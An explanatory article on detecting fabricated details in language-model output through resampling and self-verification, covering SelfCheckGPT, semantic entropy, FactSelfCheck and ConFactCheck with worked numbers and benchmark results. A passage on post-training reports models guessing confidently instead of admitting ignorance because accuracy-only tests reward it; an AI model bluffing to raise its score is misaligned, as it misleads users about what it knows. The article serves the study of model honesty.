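# Detecting fabricated details about entities by repeated sampling and self-verification

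## Why invented details change between samples

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. When a user asks about a book, person or event that does not exist, a model will often answer anyway and invent an author, a date of birth or a place. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but that word also covers many other failures. Fabrication is the narrower term for an invented detail stated as fact.

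Since about 2023, researchers have developed methods that catch fabrications without looking anything up. Most rely on the observation that asking a model the same question in a fresh session tends to change invented details but leave well-known facts the same. Some methods compare the repeated answers (resampling), while others ask the model questions about its own claims (self-verification).

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The question was the same each time, so the variation came from the way the model produces text.

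### How a model draws its words

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each pick also affects the later ones, so after "The author is Margaret" the next token will probably begin a surname.

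Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these stay the same at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

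Detection methods commonly use both low and high temperatures. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, took one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and drew ten more at temperature 1 to see how much they varied. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step so that the variation would not come from very improbable choices.

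Temperature 0 should give the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the difference to server load. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and that order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. The company's researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which are both true. This kind of variation comes from the hardware and mostly affects wording, so detecting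 fabrication by repeated sampling requires a higher temperature.

### Peaked and flat distributions

The central hypothesis, from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), is that a well-learned fact gives a peaked probability distribution over the next word, so repeated samples agree, while a gap in what the model has learned gives a flat one, so they differ. For example, a model that has seen Lionel Messi's name many times in training gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a" and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the word the model produces is likely to be wrong.

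The constructed answers below show the pattern for a famous novel and for a title that is pure invention.

| Sample | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Who wrote *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane Austen. | Eleanor Whitcombe. |
| 2 | The author is Jane Austen. | It is a 1998 novel by Tomas Verrall. |
| 3 | Jane Austen wrote it. | Marguerite Sollis wrote it. |
| 4 | Jane Austen, who published it in 1813. | The author is Daniel Oakhurst. |
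| 5 | It is a novel by Jane Austen. | The poet Iris Penhallow. |

If the model puts 99% on Austen, five samples will all name her about 95% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50 plausible names for the invented title, all five samples will differ from one another about 81% of the time, and all five will agree about once in six million tries. Real distributions are less even, but the gap is wide enough that even a few samples can be informative.

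The same thing happens in real models. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for the function of a protein called stard10. One answer said it inhibits the mTOR pathway, another said it organises the cell's skeleton, and a third said it regulates the exchange of DNA when sex cells form. A fourth was close to the truth, which is that the protein carries lipids. When they asked which European country has fado as its national music, every answer was Portugal.

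The five answers in the left-hand column of the table are worded differently but mean the same thing, so a method that counted differences in wording would wrongly flag them as invented. Semantic entropy, the measure in the title of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

The hypothesis also has two weak points. First, a model's distribution over answers can be flat even when the model knows the facts. Many people are named John Smith, and a model with perfect knowledge of all of them would still give varying answers about "John Smith". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate uncertainty in the question from uncertainty in the model. Second, a model can fill a gap with the same wrong detail every time, so that the samples agree on something false.

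### Invention, bad data and bad reasoning

Resampling is suited to detecting only some kinds of hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, sometimes correctly names the G12C mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly names G12D.

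Invented details differ from errors that a model has learned from bad data. A model may well repeat the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains in every sample, because the claim appeared many times in its training text.

Answers can also vary because of faulty reasoning, even when the model has all the facts it needs. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The right answer is 1. They attribute the errors to models representing text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Varying answers are therefore a sign of error, but they don't show whether the model lacks a fact or is reasoning badly.

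Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. For Kim and colleagues, it is a confident error that survives every rewording of the question and every change of seed or temperature. They call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". They also exclude answers in which the model admits doubt, and they found that only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Below, "confabulation" has only Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and "fabrication" covers any invented detail stated as fact, whether or not it changes between samples.

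*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes groundedness from correctness. A statement is grounded if the training data support it, and correct if it is true. The myth about the brain is grounded but incorrect. A model can also make up a paper title that turns out to exist, which is ungrounded but correct, though the paper found this quite rare. Agreement between samples is evidence that a statement is grounded, but it is evidence of truth only so far as the training text was right.

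### Why models guess

Models often don't answer "I don't know" to questions about an unfamiliar book, even though they could. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for this, one from each stage of training.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, the rate of fabrication after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The intuition comes from Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen once in a sample is a good guide to how many remain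 unseen.

The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the calendar, which helps explain why repeated samples give different dates. Later training can disturb calibration, so a finished product may not keep this spread.

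References fit this account less well. Authors advertise their publications, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant and should discourage bluffing. But most of the well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right 20.6% of the time, wrong 76.8% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini was right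 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8% of the time, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made well over three times as many errors.

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped declining to answer, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how readily they guessed, and a model that guesses more makes more errors for a detector to catch.

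### A false detail or a nonexistent entity

Whether a detail is false is easily confused with whether the thing it describes exists. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) makes a related distinction. A model that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts a known fact about a real country. A model that names Sarah Collins as the first person on Mars invents an achievement that nobody has, so there is no correct name to replace hers.

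Every detail about a nonexistent entity is false, but false details don't imply that the entity doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, a real person, and a detector would be right to distrust all three. Inconsistent answers show that the model lacks the detail, but they don't show on their own that the entity is invented.

Asking a model directly whether something exists is not a reliable check, because the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens, then questioned six fairly small open models. An answer counted as a hallucination unless it declined or denied that the item existed. The models hallucinated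 16.2% of the time when asked whether the item existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A question about meaning assumes that the item exists, and models tend to accept that assumption.

### What a detector can see, and how to read its score

Detection methods differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box methods read its internal states, for example by training a small classifier on them to recognise false statements. Grey-box methods need only the probabilities of the output tokens. Black-box methods need only the output text, so they work on commercial systems that provide nothing else.

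Resampling can partly make up for not having access to a model's probabilities. If a model names Austen in nineteen samples out of twenty, its probability of doing so is probably near 95%. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of counting on GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. On other models, counting worked about as well as using the model's own probabilities. Another model's probabilities are a poorer substitute. Manakul and colleagues got noticeably worse results when they used LLaMA's in place of GPT-3's.

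Most papers score a detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to what a user will experience.

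Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and it depends heavily on how common fabrications are. For example, a detector might catch 80% of fabrications and wrongly flag 10% of true answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 89%. If only 20 are fabricated, it flags 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, and its precision drops to 14%.

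A precision figure means little without its baseline. Manakul and colleagues report AUC-PR, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, on a 0 to 100 scale. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83 at finding false sentences, but random flagging would score 73, because 73% of the sentences in the test contained an inaccuracy. The same probabilities scored 54 at picking out the accurate sentences, where the baseline was only 27.

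## Comparing one answer with many resampled answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from Manakul and colleagues, scores each sentence of a longer text by the agreement between samples. It is a black-box method and uses no outside source. Researchers usually compare newer detectors against it.

### One main answer and twenty samples

Manakul and colleagues generated the main answer, the text to be checked, at temperature 0, then gave the same model the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. A program splits the main answer into sentences and compares each one with all 20 samples. Scores range from about 0 for sentences the samples support to about 1 for sentences they don't. The main answer's overall score is the average of its sentence scores.

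The samples may be full of errors themselves. All that counts is whether they repeat the claims in the main answer.

The paper tries five ways of making the comparison.

BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing their words as a language model represents them in context. For each sentence of the main answer, the method finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the 20 similarities and subtracts the result from 1. Similarity is a rough measure of agreement, because two sentences that differ only in a year of birth are still very similar.

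The question-answering variant uses one model to write multiple-choice questions about a sentence and another to answer them, once from the main answer and once from each sample. The score is roughly the share of samples that lead to a different choice. Samples that don't contain enough information to answer the question count for less.

The n-gram variant builds a very simple language model from word counts in the samples and the main answer, then scores each sentence by how unlikely its least likely word is. If the main answer names Leeds as a birthplace and none of the samples mentions Leeds, the sentence gets a high score. This is the only variant whose score can exceed 1.

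The fourth variant uses an entailment model, a small classifier that reads two texts and judges whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It produces a raw number for each verdict. The method drops the neutral one and converts the other two, e for entailment and c for contradiction, into a probability:

P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

With e = 1 and c = 3, this gives 0.88. The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

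score = [P₁(contradiction) + … + P_N(contradiction)] / N

The last variant puts the question to a large language model. The prompt contains one sample as "context" and one sentence from the main answer, and asks whether the context supports the sentence, Yes or No. Yes counts as 0, No as 1, and anything else as 0.5. GPT-3 gave a plain Yes or No 98% of the time. The score is again an average, where xₙ is the value for sample n:

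score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose a sentence in the main answer states that a chemist was born in Leeds in 1952. If 17 of the 20 samples fail to support it, the score is 17/20 = 0.85. A user could treat that score as a warning, or a system could act on it automatically. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) applies the same kind of check to short factual questions. The model gives its temperature-0 answer only if at least half of the samples agree with it, and otherwise abstains.

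The entailment and prompt variants score a sample differently when it omits a detail. If a sample never mentions where the chemist was born, it doesn't support the sentence, so the correct reply to the prompt is No and the sample adds a full point. The entailment model would probably choose "neutral", which the formula ignores, so the result is near 0.5 if the values for entailment and contradiction are close. Either way, a true but minor detail that only a few samples include will look suspicious.

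### The test on GPT-3 biographies

No standard set of real model errors existed at the time, so Manakul and colleagues built one. They took 238 subjects, mostly people, from WikiBio, a collection of the openings of Wikipedia biographies. To avoid very obscure subjects, they drew only from the longest fifth of the articles. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, then the strongest model available) wrote a Wikipedia-style passage on each subject, for a total of 1,908 sentences.

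Human annotators labelled 39.9% of the sentences as major inaccurate (wholly invented), 33.1% as minor inaccurate (partly wrong but on topic), and 27.0% as accurate. The 73% error rate applies to that model and prompt and is weak evidence about current systems. The table gives AUC-PR on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Method | Finding any error | Finding wholly invented sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
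|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3's own probabilities (best result) | 87.5 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |

The prompt variant came first in every column, with the entailment model close behind in two of them. The other three variants were worse at finding errors than the best baseline built on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which uses only the least likely token in each sentence. How well comparing samples works therefore depends heavily on the quality of the comparison.

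Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment model as the most practical choice, since the prompt variant needs a call to a large model for each pair of sentence and sample. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses the entailment model for the same reason. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, includes the BERTScore variant.

Much of the prompt variant's drop from 93.4 to 53.2 comes from the change in baseline. Wholly invented sentences are rarer, so random flagging scores only 29.7. Even so, the prompt variant covered about three quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score when detecting any error, but only a third when detecting wholly invented sentences.

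The harder task depends on how much of a sentence is wrong, but the score only reflects how many samples fail to support it. If a sentence gets the chemist's profession and nationality right but the year of birth wrong, all 20 samples may fail to support it, giving it a score of 1.0, the same as a sentence with nothing true in it. Human annotators also found the distinction hard. On 201 sentences that two people labelled, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 when choosing between accurate and inaccurate, and 0.60 when choosing among all three labels.

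The harder task also leaves out 32 passages that GPT-3 invented entirely. These are the closest thing in the data to descriptions of nonexistent entities, because GPT-3 attached a made-up life to a real name. But every subject is real, so the experiment doesn't test whether resampling can detect that a person never existed.

Whole passages are easier to rank than sentences. The prompt variant's passage scores correlated with human scores at 78.3, where 100 is perfect, compared with 57.8 for the best of GPT-3's probability measures.

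### How many samples, and how good a substitute for a source

With four samples, the prompt variant can give a sentence only five different scores, ignoring the rare unclear replies. If half of all possible samples would support a sentence, a score based on four samples will typically be off by about 0.25, and one based on twenty by about 0.11. Adding samples should make the score more accurate, but by less each time.

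Manakul and colleagues found that the correlation for passages was 76.5 with four samples and 78.3 with twenty. The word-count variant needed the most samples before its results levelled off, because a few short texts provide very little data for building even a simple language model.

These figures come from using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to judge GPT-3's text. When GPT-3 judged its own text with four samples, the correlation was 73.1, and weaker models failed at the task. SelfCheckGPT's best results are thus not strictly a self-check, because a different model reads the samples from the model being checked.

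Later studies also found that about five samples are enough for most purposes. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) repeated the WikiBio test with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and results improved steeply up to five samples and only slightly from five to twenty. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker et al., 2025) compared five and twenty samples on WebQA, a set of short factual questions, and got an AUC-PR of 0.54 both times.

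Sawczyn and colleagues found, however, that on a second set of texts, FavaMultiSamples, scores for finding false sentences fell as they added samples. They suggest that methods with few samples treat ordinary variation as error, and that the fall may reflect better-calibrated scores. They also point out that a detector can get a high AUC-PR by giving every sentence the same score. With one or two samples, many sentences get the same score, so the high AUC-PR there may partly be an artefact of the measure.

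Manakul and colleagues checked resampling against a trustworthy text by replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The prompt variant scored 93.6 with the article and 93.4 with samples at finding any error, so disagreements among GPT-3's samples were almost as informative as Wikipedia for this task. The article helped more with finer distinctions, raising the score for wholly invented sentences from 53.2 to 65.3 and for accurate sentences from 67.1 to 73.1.

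The score on the harder task is still 65.3 when a genuine source replaces the resampled answers, so resampling can't be the only source of difficulty. The yes-or-no question also contributes, as does the fact that one paragraph of Wikipedia doesn't contain every true fact about a person. The word-count variant did much worse with the article because a single paragraph gives it too few words to count.

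### Two sentences instead of twenty samples

Samples often omit the detail in question, and an omission is hard to interpret. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by prompting the model to address the same point twice. Their method works through a text sentence by sentence and has three steps.

The first step generates a second version of each sentence. A small program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He; was born; August 15, 1955". Given the preceding text, the subject and the relation, the model then writes a sentence that supplies the object. In the second step, a model explains whether the two sentences contradict each other, then answers Yes or No. In the third, it removes the conflicting information and keeps the rest.

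For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. When asked to fill in the blank, it wrote that he was born in 1960. The judge detected the conflict, and the corrected text gives only his country of birth, the United States. Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong.

The share of sentences that lead to a contradiction depends heavily on how tightly the prompt constrains the second sentence. When Mündler and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue the text, only 5.1% of sentences led to a contradiction, because the new sentence was often about something else. Asking it to rephrase the original produced contradictions for 0.2%, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Asking it to fill in a blank produced them for 17.7%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

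A contradiction is stronger evidence than a low rate of support, since two contradictory statements can't both be true. But it doesn't show which one is false. In ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false 63.1% of the time. In the rest, one of them was true, and if that was the original, the correction deletes a true detail.

The judge also makes mistakes. When ChatGPT judged its own text, 84% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83% of those that existed. These figures measure how well it recognises contradictions, not whether it finds every false sentence. If a model gives the same false date both times, there is no contradiction to find, as Mündler and colleagues acknowledge.

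They report that their method clearly beats SelfCheckGPT, but they compared it only with the word-count, BERTScore and question-answering variants, and left out the two that did best in the original tests.

### Scoring single facts

A sentence can hold several facts, and a sentence score doesn't show which one is wrong. Manakul and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. Sawczyn and colleagues address it with FactSelfCheck, which scores each fact separately. A language model breaks the main answer into triples such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure". The WikiBio passages averaged 3.2 triples per sentence.

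One version of the method then asks the model whether each sample supports each fact, and averages the answers as SelfCheckGPT does. Another version also breaks the samples into triples and counts how often the fact turns up:

fact score = 1 − (samples containing the fact / all samples)

The method scores a sentence by taking the highest score among its facts, because one false fact makes the whole sentence false.

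FactSelfCheck was no better than SelfCheckGPT at finding sentences with errors in the GPT-3 biographies. It scored 92.5, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, with the same Llama model as judge, scored 93.6. FactSelfCheck did better at identifying which individual facts were wrong. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. On these, FactSelfCheck scored 93.4 and SelfCheckGPT 86.2, with chance at 65.8. This comparison favours FactSelfCheck, because SelfCheckGPT doesn't score facts, so each fact was given the average score of the sentences it appeared in.

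The two methods caught nearly the same number of false facts, 3,530 and 3,503 out of 3,705. But SelfCheckGPT wrongly flagged 68% of the 1,783 true facts, while FactSelfCheck flagged 47%. Scoring facts separately mainly reduces how often true facts are flagged because a false one appears in the same sentence.

Sawczyn and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the flagged items and asked it to correct the biographies from its own knowledge. Wikipedia supported 23% of the resulting sentences when GPT-4o had no list, 25% when it had a list of suspect sentences, and 31% when it had a list of suspect facts. They report the last result as a 35.5% increase, which is relative to the 23% baseline, and 64% of the sentences were still false. They also chose the cut-offs for flagging on the same biographies, which tends to make both methods look better than they are.

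FavaMultiSamples is a better test of how the methods perform when errors are less common. It contains 460 answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 to varied questions, and 21.7% of the sentences are false. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant scored 46.9 at finding them, and the best version of FactSelfCheck scored 48.5. The entailment model, which had been about one point behind the prompt variant on the biographies, fell to 32.6. The version of ChatGPT that wrote the answers was no longer available, so the samples came from a later version, and some of the disagreement between answers and samples may come from the change of version.

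Breaking text into smaller units also helped in a wider comparison by Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, where scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. They tested several models on long answers, including answers to 400 new questions on science and geography.

Bouchard and colleagues also compared ways of scoring a claim. The simplest uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each full sampled answer is to entail the claim, then averages the estimates. More elaborate methods match the claim to the closest claim in each sample, turn the original claim into a question and sample answers to it, or build a network linking claims to the answers that contain them. The simple method did as well as these or better. They also found that leaving low-scoring claims out of the final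 answer was very effective at improving its accuracy.

Some methods have no main answer and instead compare the sampled answers with each other to produce one overall score. *HalluScan* (2026) draws five answers at temperature 0.7, breaks each into claims and compares every pair. Agreement is the number of claims that two answers share, divided by the number of different claims across both. Two answers with four claims each, three of them in common, have an agreement of 3/5. Omissions lower the agreement, so two entirely true answers that select different facts will look inconsistent.

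### Checking only the key facts

Gupta and colleagues' method, ConFactCheck, cuts the work down further by checking only key facts, which it takes to be the names, dates and numbers in the answer. A small model writes a question for each fact, the language model answers it at low temperature, and another model (GPT-4.1-mini) decides whether the new answer matches the old one. For example, if a text gives 1978, 1986 and 2006 as Argentina's World Cup wins, one question is when Argentina won. If the model replies 1978, 1986 and 2022, the method flags the dates because the answers don't match.

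Even when the new answer matches the fact, ConFactCheck flags the fact if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer and a uniform distribution. This step raised the AUC-PR by 1% to 18%, depending on the model and the question set. ConFactCheck needs token probabilities for this step, so it isn't strictly a black-box method.

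Gupta and colleagues tested it with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On three sets of short questions, it matched or beat SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant in four of the six combinations of model and question set, using an average of 3.8 model calls compared with 20 samples. On the GPT-3 biographies it was clearly worse, scoring 0.86 against 0.92 with Llama and 0.85 against 0.90 with Qwen. For longer texts, asking once about selected details didn't fully replace comparing them with 20 samples.

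The choice of key facts seems to matter little. When Gupta and colleagues picked random words in place of names and dates, the scores hardly changed. For example, Llama's score on one set of questions went from 0.73 to 0.72. Most of the gain probably comes from asking narrow questions and checking probabilities.

Narrow questions can also give a misleading result for an answer as a whole. In one case, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, though it was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the whole answer because of the date, which counted as a false alarm because the model had answered the question correctly.

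### Stronger judges and a harder subject

Researchers still use the WikiBio sentences, although GPT-3 is long out of date. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare three ways of checking an answer against the samples. The first extends the word counts so that close synonyms count together, the second trains larger models to judge entailment, and the third gives SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no prompt to newer models, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

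Counting synonyms raised the score for finding errors from 85.6 to 87.0. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the judge in the prompt method raised that score only from 93.4 to 94.1, as it was already high and had little room to improve. Given the same kind of samples, a stronger judge mainly helps to recognise accurate sentences, where GPT-4o scored 75.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 67.1. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 70.7.

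Muhammed and colleagues also tested the methods on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, with one serving as the main answer and the other four as samples. Only 137 of the main answers were fully correct.

They report that the methods still detected wrong solutions well, with scores mostly between 85 and 96, but struggled to recognise correct ones. However, 86.3% of the solutions contained an error, so random flagging would score about 86 at detecting wrong ones, and the extended word counts, at 87.2, did almost no better. The yes-or-no prompt was clearly better than chance, scoring 92 to 96 depending on the judge, and the best entailment models reached 93. Detection of correct solutions, for which chance is 13.7, scored 30.6 with GPT-4o as judge and 57.6 with GPT-3.5.

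Biographies suit resampling because a date or birthplace either recurs across samples or doesn't. Mathematical solutions are harder to compare because two correct ones can use different methods and two wrong ones can share most of their steps. Muhammed and colleagues also had to judge each solution as a whole because mathematical text is hard to divide into sentences, so they couldn't use the sentence-level comparisons that help with ordinary prose.

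## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy scores a question, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one main answer. Semantic entropy is 0 when all the sampled answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it for short factual answers in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A year later, Farquhar and colleagues changed the formula and extended the method to longer texts.

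### Why entropy over wordings misleads

Entropy is a standard measure of how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0. An even choice between two outcomes has ln 2 = 0.69, and an even choice among ten has ln 10 = 2.30.

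Entropy can overstate a language model's uncertainty about meaning if every distinct text counts as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. One model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so its entropy is 0.94. Another answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Its entropy is also 0.94, although it names Paris nine times out of ten. Combining the two answers that mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. The problem is worse for sentences than for single words, because a sentence can be worded in many more ways.

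### Sampling, clustering and computing

The method has three steps. The first is resampling, usually ten times.

Next, a program groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they share a cluster. The entailment judge must also be given the question, because the single word "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own.

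The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster and adds it to that cluster if the two answers entail each other. If it finds no match, the answer starts a new cluster. Checking one member is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because most answers fall into a few clusters.

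Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, an existing small model trained to recognise entailment, as the judge. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage of text. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, which agreed well with human raters.

The last step is to compute the entropy over clusters. If p(s) is the probability that the model gives to an answer s, the probability of a cluster C is

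P(C) = (sum of p(s) over the answers in C) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers)

and the semantic entropy is

SE = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …]

Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as p(s). These means can add up to more than 1, so the formula divides by their total. They concede that the length adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it works fairly well in practice.

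For black-box use, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the answers, the same counting that they applied to GPT-4:

P(C) ≈ (number of sampled answers in C) / (number of sampled answers)

The 2023 formula instead took an unweighted average of −ln P(C) over the clusters, so a cluster with one answer counted as much as a cluster with nine. For two clusters with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 1.20, while the weighted formula gives 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting gave much better results.

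### Ten answers about an invented book

Suppose we ask a model ten times who wrote *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*, the invented title used earlier. The answers below are made up for illustration, and each row is one cluster.

| Author named | Answers | Share P | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleanor Whitcombe | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Tomas Verrall | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Marguerite Sollis | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
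| Daniel Oakhurst | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, the same as for an even choice among about 3.6 authors. It would be 0 if all ten answers named Whitcombe and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each named a different author.

Weighting answers by their token probabilities can change the entropy. Suppose the length-adjusted probability is 0.6 for each answer that names Whitcombe, 0.4 for each that names Verrall, and 0.3 for each of the others. The clusters then total 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by their sum, 4.5, gives shares of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The entropy falls to 1.14 because the most common answer has a larger share than it does by count alone.

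Neither version depends on which answer is true. If the book were real and Whitcombe had written it, the same ten answers would still score 1.28.

### Results on short questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The largest one they used, with 30 billion parameters, answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. When the model got a trivia question wrong, ten answers contained 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so most of the signal there came from the number of meanings, and entropy added a little by accounting for how many answers shared each one. On CoQA, counting did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.66.

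In the broader 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read the answer. They used GPT-4 to check whether each model's low-temperature answer matched the reference answer.

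Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Plain entropy over wordings scored 0.691. P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state to predict whether an answer is right scored 0.687.

Semantic entropy was also steady, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It needs no training examples, whereas the trained classifier got worse when its training and test questions came from different sets, a serious drawback in a detector meant for unfamiliar subjects.

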